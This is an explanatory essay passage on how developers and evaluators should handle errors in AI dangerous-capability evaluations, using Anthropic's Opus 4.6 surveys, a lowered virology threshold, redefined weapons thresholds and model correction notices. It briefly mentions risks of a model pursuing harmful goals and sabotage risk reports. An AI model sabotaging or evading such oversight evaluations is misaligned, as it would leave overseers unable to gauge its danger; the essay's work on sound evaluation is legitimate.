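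It is unclear whether five positive answers would have changed the determination. Anthropic had set no threshold for the survey in advance. It expected a model with the capability to receive many positive answers from most or all parts of the company, so five out of 16 might not have been enough. In that case, the company could have reported the five answers, explained its doubts about them and reached the same decision.

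Mowshowitz's other criticism seems more serious. He argues that the survey asked the wrong question, because an employee who sees a 10% chance that the model has reached the threshold will answer no, even though a 10% chance is too high to rule it out. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, all of them would still have answered no. Under the cost rule, a cut-off of 50% makes sense only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Asking each person for a probability would have avoided this problem and made the result less sensitive to a single changed answer.

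Who was surveyed also matters. Earlier surveys focused on heavy users of the model, while this one deliberately included staff from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users' jobs may be unusually easy to automate, but recognised that people need experience with a model to judge it. Mowshowitz hoped that everyone who gave an opinion knew about the scaffold that produced the 427-fold speedup. Anyone who didn't would have been guessing about better tools without knowing the most relevant result.

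Despite these criticisms, he agreed that Opus 4.6 was probably getting close to the threshold without having reached it.

### A moved line in a virology trial

A determination can also change, or stay the same, because the developer has moved a threshold. In the other biology trial, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted critical failures (serious mistakes) out of a possible 18, so a lower count meant the model had helped more.

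In earlier rounds, Anthropic said that an average below 25%, or 4.5 failures, would be an important signal of growing capability. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 10%, or 1.8 failures. The table shows the results for three models.

| Model | Time for the task | Average critical failures | Distance above 4.5 | Distance above 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
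| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

Nobody had miscounted the failures, so changing the line was not a correction. All three models were above both lines, so no verdict changed, but the results looked much more comfortable. Opus 4.5 was 1.1 failures above the old line and 3.8 above the new one. A future model that left participants with an average of three failures would have fallen below the old line, but Anthropic could still rule out the capability under the new one.

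Anthropic made the change after further analysis and consultation with experts, and said that the new threshold better represented the obstacles people would meet in practice. This is plausible, because a single critical failure may be enough to ruin a protocol, so participants who average four are probably still a long way from success. But a participant who makes no critical failures is more worrying than the average suggests, and lowering the threshold for the average makes such a person easier to overlook.

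The time limits may matter more than any marking error. The more days participants had, the fewer failures they made, whichever model they used. Opus 4.6 looks slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but its users had one day less, and Anthropic accepted that this could explain some of the difference. With a fourth day, Opus 4.6's users might have come closer to the old threshold.

Anthropic did well to publish both thresholds and the scores, which lets anyone apply the old rule. It would have done better still to say whether it chose the new threshold before or after seeing the results for Opus 4.6.

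Anthropic has since reworded an entire capability threshold. Its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May 2026, Anthropic changed it to cover models that can functionally substitute for scarce human experts in developing weapons that could do harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. In its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic described this as a clarification and said its earlier arguments would still work.

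The new definition includes weapons that would do less damage, but it could exclude a model that met the old definition by making an expert team much faster without replacing any of its specialists. A developer that redefines a threshold in this way should recheck its closest earlier decisions under both definitions.

Anthropic was more careful with an RNA design test in the same document. It found that two new measures distinguished better between recent models. It reported both, but kept its thresholds on the original measures so that the results stayed comparable with earlier reports and with human participants' scores.

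### Errors towards "safe" and errors towards "dangerous"

An evaluator should correct marks the same way whether the correction raises or lowers the score, but she should act sooner on corrections that raise it. Suppose someone shows that the finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability probably depended on an item wrongly marked as failed. The developer can add safeguards while it rechecks the test and remove them later if they prove unnecessary. If it waits and the model does have the capability, someone may misuse it in the meantime and cause harm that a later correction can't undo.

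When a correction lowers the model's score, the developer should keep its safeguards until the recheck is complete. One test wrongly scored as a pass is weak evidence that the model is safe, especially if the evaluator hasn't looked for tests wrongly scored as fails.

Anthropic already builds some of this caution into its testing. It tests several versions of each model, including some without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, and for many tests it reports the best score any version achieved.

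The way testers run a model can also make it look safer than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its earlier evaluations had not used basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. But regrading the answers could not have revealed the problem, because the graders may have marked them all correctly. An evaluator who finds a surprisingly low score should therefore check how the testers ran the model as well as how they marked its answers.

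The objection is that needless safeguards also do harm. Filters that block dangerous questions about viruses also block some biologists with good reasons to ask, which is why Anthropic lets trusted users apply for exemptions. Delays lose a developer money and customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

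This last argument has some force against a long pause by a single company, but much less against keeping an existing filter for another month while somebody rechecks a test. It also comes from a company that would lose money by pausing, although that doesn't make it wrong. The sensible response to a doubtful rule-out is usually the least burdensome safeguard that would cover the risk until the recheck is finished.

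Caution can also go too far if people add it at every step. Suppose an evaluator marks every doubtful answer as a pass, the developer sets a low threshold to be safe, and the executives add safeguards whenever a score comes close. Each step may be reasonable, but together they make it hard to tell what the score means. It is clearer to mark answers neutrally and put the caution into the threshold or the response.

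Erring on the side of caution about Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research would have changed little in practice. If Anthropic had reversed its determination and decided that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, perhaps because the five original survey answers turned out to be right, its policy would have required the ASL-3 security standard and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals. The standard was already in place, and Anthropic published its promised sabotage risk report anyway.

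A reversal in biology would have mattered more, because Anthropic would have had to conclude that the model needed ASL-4 safeguards, which it was not applying. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. An error in the biology trials could have delayed the release, so a reviewer's time is better spent on those trials than on the 45 coding tasks.

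### Mistakes under Anthropic's current policy

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, its commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. In the current version, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take by itself from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. A correction showing that a model has crossed a threshold still matters, but Anthropic's response may be smaller than the one it recommends for the industry.

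The company also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong overall argument instead. This avoids giving too much weight to one arbitrary line, but it makes a decisive correction harder to recognise. Without a fixed rule, a reviewer has to show that the argument fails once the result is corrected, and the developer can usually find another way to support its conclusion.

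Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models, their safeguards and the overall level of risk. It also promises a separate analysis in some cases, such as when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For some models used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that they pose significantly greater risks.

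These promises concern new models and don't clearly cover the discovery that an old analysis was wrong. If Anthropic learned that it had underestimated a model it had already assessed, the model might not count as more capable than those whose risks it had "publicly analyzed", because that model would already be one of them. The company could correct the analysis at once, as it has done with benchmark scores, but a promise to do so within 30 days whenever an error weakens a determination would make the obligation clear.

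Correcting errors promptly is more important now that one determination can depend on another. Anthropic ran no biology trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming for Opus 4.8. It argued that the model was no more dangerous than Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it had already judged to be below the threshold for novel weapons. If someone found a serious error in the assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have to reconsider Opus 4.8 as well, even if every item in Opus 4.8's own tests was scored correctly.

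A grading error affected the comparison between the two models. Opus 4.8 got past the DNA screening test for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none, which seemed to contradict the claim that Opus 4.8 was no more dangerous than Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that the grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.

The error didn't affect the safeguards, because Anthropic doesn't use this test for its determinations and already applies the relevant protections to both models. But it came to light in a result that challenged the company's conclusion. If the script had instead been too generous to Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 would have looked safer by comparison, and nobody would have had a reason to check. A developer arguing that a new model is no worse than an old one should therefore check the old model's high scores as carefully as its low ones.

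Outside reviewers might catch such errors, but Anthropic's firmest commitment to external review applies only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. An error that wrongly keeps a model below that threshold could also remove the guarantee of a review that might have caught it. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request a review. Anthropic also commissions a review of its compliance with the policy about once a year, but this covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were correct.

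GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic uses separate documents to handle legal requirements that go beyond it, including those in California's AI safety law, SB 53. A correction that changes nothing under the policy may therefore still have legal consequences.

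## What should a corrected evaluation report say?

A corrected evaluation report should state what was wrong, how the scores changed and which conclusions still stand. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers what a developer should include when it first publishes a result, but its checklist has no item on corrections. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory that changes an issued report to identify the changed information clearly and, where appropriate, give the reason. Before issuing a correction, an evaluator has to establish that there was an error and find out what it affected.

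### From a complaint to a corrected score

Suppose a developer complains that item 12 of a test has a second right answer. The evaluator should first check the complaint against the scoring rule in force when she marked the item. *ITC Guidelines for Quality Control in Scoring, Test Analysis, and Reporting* (Allalouf, 2011) advises testers to keep a document they can use to defend the scoring of every item. If that document shows that the question writer considered the second answer and excluded it for a good reason, the developer is asking for a new rule. If the writer overlooked the second answer, the mark was wrong.

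She then applies the fix to every model she scored on the item, including those whose developers didn't complain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators may prompt models differently to get the best out of each, but says they should always judge the outputs by the same criteria and with the same graders. She needs an old model's saved responses to regrade it. The network recommends keeping full logs of the model and of any language-model judge, along with the model and code versions and the settings.

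The next step is to recompute the score, margin and verdict from the individual marks. Adding a point to the published total by hand is quicker but risks a second mistake. Allalouf warns against hand-editing score reports for this reason and recommends regenerating them.

The evaluator also has to check every conclusion that used the old score. Laboratories do the same when they find a faulty instrument. PJLA (2021), an American body that accredits laboratories, gives the example of an instrument found to have been outside its permitted error. The laboratory must check whether this affected any statements of compliance it sent to customers, and keep a record of the investigation. PJLA calls this reverse traceability. An evaluator can likewise trace a faulty item to each score that included it, and then to each sentence, caption, ranking or later report that relied on one of those scores.

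Some of these uses are easy to miss. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of how well AI agents predict their own success. An agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the Princeton researchers removed items with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, nearly every agent scored better on these tests.

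A single grading error can have a large effect on a confidence-based measure such as the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.95², or about 0.90, to the total if the grader marks it wrong, and 0.0025 if the grader marks it right. On a 20-item test, correcting that mark from wrong to right lowers the average by 0.045. If the average was 0.10, the error accounted for nearly half of it.

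Next, the evaluator uses the cause of the error and the margin to decide whether to review other items. If the review will take weeks and could reverse the verdict, she should publish a short notice that the result is under review, as Epoch AI did before it corrected FrontierMath. When the review is finished, she can publish the full correction and tell the people who relied on the old result.

### Regrade, accept, remove or re-run

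The evaluator can treat a faulty item in four ways, and the choice can determine whether a model passes. Allalouf's guidelines don't recommend one over the others. Suppose two models take the 20-item test, which has a pass mark of 70%. Item 12 turns out to be ambiguous and has two correct answers, but the key lists only one. The first model gave the unlisted answer and scored 13, while the second gave the listed answer and scored 14.

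| Treatment of item 12 | Model that gave the unlisted answer | Model that gave the listed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the marks alone | 13 of 20 (65%), fail | 14 of 20 (70%), pass |
| Accept both answers | 14 of 20 (70%), pass | 14 of 20 (70%), pass |
| Remove the item | 13 of 19 (68.4%), fail | 13 of 19 (68.4%), fail |
| Reword the item and re-run it | 13 or 14 of 20 | 13 or 14 of 20 |

Accepting both answers seems fairest here, because both models correctly answered the question they were asked. Removing the item would take away a point that the second model had earned.

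Simple regrading is fair when the question was sound and only the answer key or the grader was wrong. The evaluator marks the saved responses again and changes nothing else.

Accepting several answers is fair when each of them satisfies the question as worded. But a developer may argue for whatever answer its own model gave. The evaluator can reduce this risk by asking an expert to list every acceptable answer without seeing any model's response, and then marking all the models against that list.

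Removing an item is fair when no answer can be right, for example because the question refers to a missing picture. The evaluator must remove it for every model, and decide whether to adjust the pass mark if she set it as a number of correct answers. Allalouf's 2007 module treats removal as a normal step before final scores go out. Testers then repeat their statistical checks on the remaining items and compare the pass and fail rates with what they expected. Removal after publication needs more justification, because the evaluator already knows which models it will help.

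Re-running the item is fair when the model never had a proper chance at it, perhaps because the wording was wrong or the connection failed. But the new result depends partly on luck, so the evaluator should use the same model version, settings and number of trials as before, re-run the item for models that passed it as well as those that failed, and accept the new results whatever they are.

If the original model is no longer available, she can't substitute its successor. *Question on Amendments to Test Reports, ISO/IEC 17025 Clause 7.8.8.1*, from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, sets no fixed list of acceptable reasons for reissuing a report, but it requires any amended result to relate to the item the laboratory originally tested. A newer model's result belongs in a new report. For the old model, she would have to remove the scored item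 or leave the score as a range.

### Where to publish the correction

A correction should appear in the report itself, even if the evaluator also announces it elsewhere. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a developer credit only for information in the model report, because readers need the evidence set out clearly in one place. Someone who opens the report a year later may never see a correction posted only on the company's blog.

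An evaluator should not change a number silently. According to NIST's (2018) summary of the laboratory rule, a laboratory that amends a report after issuing it must do so in a further document. OpenAI's unexplained edits to its Astra figures would not have met that standard.

ISO/IEC 17025 also lets a laboratory replace the whole report, if the new one has its own identifier and refers to the original. Accreditors have disagreed about whether the new report must also show what changed. The group that maintains the standard said in June 2024 that it need not. European Accreditation's *Question on Amendments to reports (ISO/IEC 17025, clause 7.8.8)* argues that it must, because a complete new report is really a reissued report with a new number, and readers would otherwise lack relevant information about the change.

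European Accreditation's reading is better for AI evaluations because hardly anyone will compare two versions of a developer's long report line by line. A customer can easily compare two versions of a calibration certificate, which may fit on a page or two.

Version numbers also help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three-part numbers for evaluations, such as 1.0.0. The last part changes for a bug fix, the middle part for an addition or adjustment, and the first part for a significant design change. Correcting an answer key would turn version 1.0.0 into 1.0.1. Removing an item probably deserves at least 1.1.0, since the new scores come from a different set of questions. Readers then know not to directly compare a score from version 1.0.1 with one from 2.0.0.

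Publishing a correction won't reach everyone who used the old score. The ISO standard requires laboratories to notify the customer and recall work where necessary, according to PJLA. An AI evaluator may not know everyone who has used a public score, but she usually knows the model's developer, any regulator who received the report, and other researchers who have told her they are using it. She can write to them and ask anyone who has copied the old score to replace it.

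### What belongs in the notice

Allalouf recommends recording the nature of each mistake, who discovered it and when, its implications, and what the testers did about it. A threshold-based evaluation also needs the margin and the status of each conclusion. A full notice therefore includes:

- the date of the correction
- what was wrong, and how the evaluator treated the item
- who found the error, and any interest they have in the result
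- the old and new scores of every model affected
- the margin before and after
- whether each conclusion that used the score still stands, and why
- what the evaluator did not recheck
- a link to the old version.

Naming the person who found the error helps readers judge whether the review was one-sided. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) likewise asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

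The old version should stay online because other people may have quoted it. If it disappears, a reader who finds the old score in someone else's paper can't tell whether that author copied it wrongly or the evaluator later changed it.

### Two model notices

Suppose the invented test of laboratory troubleshooting is a rule-out evaluation with 20 items and one trial per item. Under the published rule, a score below 14 rules out the ability to give a technician useful help. Model A scored 9 and Model B scored 13, so the report ruled out the ability for both. The first notice corrects an immaterial error:

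> This correction of 12 May 2026 changes no conclusions. The answer key for item 7 listed the wrong option because of a copying error, which Model A's developer reported on 6 May. After regrading, Model A's score rises from 9 to 10 out of 20. Model B's answer to item 7 was wrong under either key, so its score stays at 13. Both scores are still below the threshold of 14, so under the report's rule the ability remains ruled out for both models. The testing team compared the other 19 entries in the key with the question writers' list and found no more copying errors. It did not recheck whether the questions themselves are sound. This is version 1.0.1, and version 1.0.0 is still available through the link below.

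If the team had corrected only item 7, it could not safely have written "No conclusion changes", because one more copying error could have taken Model B to the threshold. The other 19 comparisons rule out that cause, but not a faulty question. The second notice deals with one:

> Correction, 3 June 2026. The testing team withdraws its conclusion that Model B could not give a technician useful help. A biologist with no connection to either developer reported on 20 May that item 12 has two correct answers, but the key listed only one. The team now accepts both. Model B gave the unlisted answer, so its score rises from 13 to 14 out of 20. Under the report's rule, only a score below the threshold of 14 rules the ability out, so the new conclusion for Model B is "ability not ruled out". This does not mean that the model has the ability. Model A gave the listed answer, so its score stays at 10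 and the conclusion about it stands. Because Model B had scored only one item below the threshold, two reviewers who had not seen the original marks rechecked all 20 items for both models. They found no other errors. They did not repeat the test or check whether better prompts would have raised either score. The team has written to both developers and to the three organisations that it knows used the report. This is version 1.0.2. Version 1.0.1 is still available through the link below.

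The second notice puts the withdrawn claim before the explanation because a reader who stops after two sentences needs to know that the old conclusion no longer holds. It also doesn't imply that Model B has passed a test of competence.

The team could also report how much the evidence has changed. With a flat prior, and treating the items as a random sample of similar questions, the probability that Model B's true pass rate is above 70% rises from about 28% to about 45%. For Model A, the first correction raises this probability only from about 1% to about 3%, so hardly anyone needs to reconsider that model.

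### What to settle before the test

Both notices are easy to write because the report had a clear rule. Evaluators who wait to set a rule until somebody finds an error will already know the result when they choose it.

The scoring rule should state what earns credit on each item, how to combine the trials, and which score counts as reaching the threshold. The *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, notes that the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to confirm its pass-or-fail rule with the customer when it reviews the request, and to include the rule in the report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly gives full credit only to reports that list the scores that would indicate a capability is present or absent, and state whether the developer set them before or after running the test.

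STREAM also asks what evidence would falsify the report's overall conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. Stating the conditions is especially useful when a conclusion rests on several tests. If a developer writes, "We would withdraw this rule-out if the model passed either biology trial," anyone can tell when a correction should change the conclusion.

An evaluator can also draft the conclusions in advance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as including the review and approval of draft reports before anyone starts work with the model. The evaluator could write one paragraph for a score below 14 and another for a score of 14 or more. If a correction later moves the score across the threshold, she replaces one paragraph with the other, and nobody has to negotiate the wording.

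A report should label results near the threshold separately. The instrument maker Rohde & Schwarz does this in its data reports, using one code for results just inside a limit and another for results just outside it (*Decision Rule for making Statements of Conformity*, 2021). An AI report could mark a score as "below the threshold, within two items". Readers would then know from the start that a small correction might reverse the verdict.

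Someone must also have the authority to rule on a disputed item. Allalouf advises testers to agree in advance on who decides, for example when a test taker proves that a question has a second correct answer. He also recommends that test takers be able to challenge their scores, and that quality-control monitors work independently of the routine scorers. In an AI evaluation, a developer should be able to challenge a mark but not decide the challenge. When a company tests its own model, an outside expert should rule on any item that could reverse a verdict. If the experts disagree, the notice should report the disagreement, just as reports under STREAM should describe notable disagreements over what the results mean.

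Large testing organisations can afford separate staff to rule on disputed items, but a small evaluator may have only three people. It could ask another evaluator to rule on those items and offer to do the same in return. This takes time, so it makes sense to reserve outside rulings for items that could affect a published conclusion.

### Would minor notices hide the important ones?

A reader who finds 40 entries about tiny score changes may miss the one that withdraws a safety claim. That is a good reason to make important corrections more prominent, but not a strong reason to omit small ones, because small errors can add up.

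The evaluator can publish every correction and place each according to its importance. A decisive correction belongs at the top of the report and beside the claim it changes. Any other material correction should appear beside the affected result, and the evaluator should notify the people likely to need it. Immaterial corrections can go in a dated list at the end. When many items change at once, a single notice can cover them all, with a table of each model's scores.

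An evaluator doesn't need to issue a public notice for errors she catches before publication. Allalouf recommends recording mistakes that testers discovered before any harm was done, but an internal log is enough for that.

The evaluator decides which corrections are minor, and she may be mistaken or have a reason to downplay an error, so even a one-line entry should include the old and new margins. A reader who sees "margin: 2 items before, 0 after" can disagree with the label "immaterial" without finding the original data.

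### Can outsiders check a correction to a secret test?

Evaluators keep many test items private because the content is dangerous or because developers might train their models on it. If item 12 is private, the public can't check whether it really has two correct answers.

Readers can check that the scores, margins and conclusions in both model notices fit the published rule, even though neither notice reveals a question or an answer. Item-level results would let them check more. The Princeton comment reports that NIST's draft advises evaluators to consider publishing such results alongside the totals, and describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. For a secret test, a table of marks by item number would let readers recalculate the score without seeing any questions, though transcripts would have to stay private.

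Readers need a trusted outsider to check the judgement about the item itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that a developer give any sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. For a correction, the body would examine the question, both answer keys and the model's response, then state publicly whether it agreed with the new mark. ISED describes a similar arrangement, in which the developer, trusted institutions and the public each receive a different level of detail. It also suggests publishing synthetic examples, so an evaluator could write a harmless question with the same fault.

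The outside body needs to know that the evaluator hasn't secretly altered the original key. Before the test, she can publish a cryptographic hash of the key, a short code that anyone can calculate from the file and that changes if the file does. She should first add a long random string to the file, because otherwise someone could find the answers by trying every possible set until the hash matched. The outside body can later use the hash to confirm that it has the original key, although this doesn't show that the key was right.

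Alternatively, an independent institution can hold the items and run the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that evaluates models on data they have not been exposed to. This protects the test better than trusting developers not to train on it. But a developer that never sees the items can't report a faulty one, so the institution loses one of the main ways evaluators learn about errors. It would have to pay for its own regular reviews, ideally by experts who didn't write the questions.
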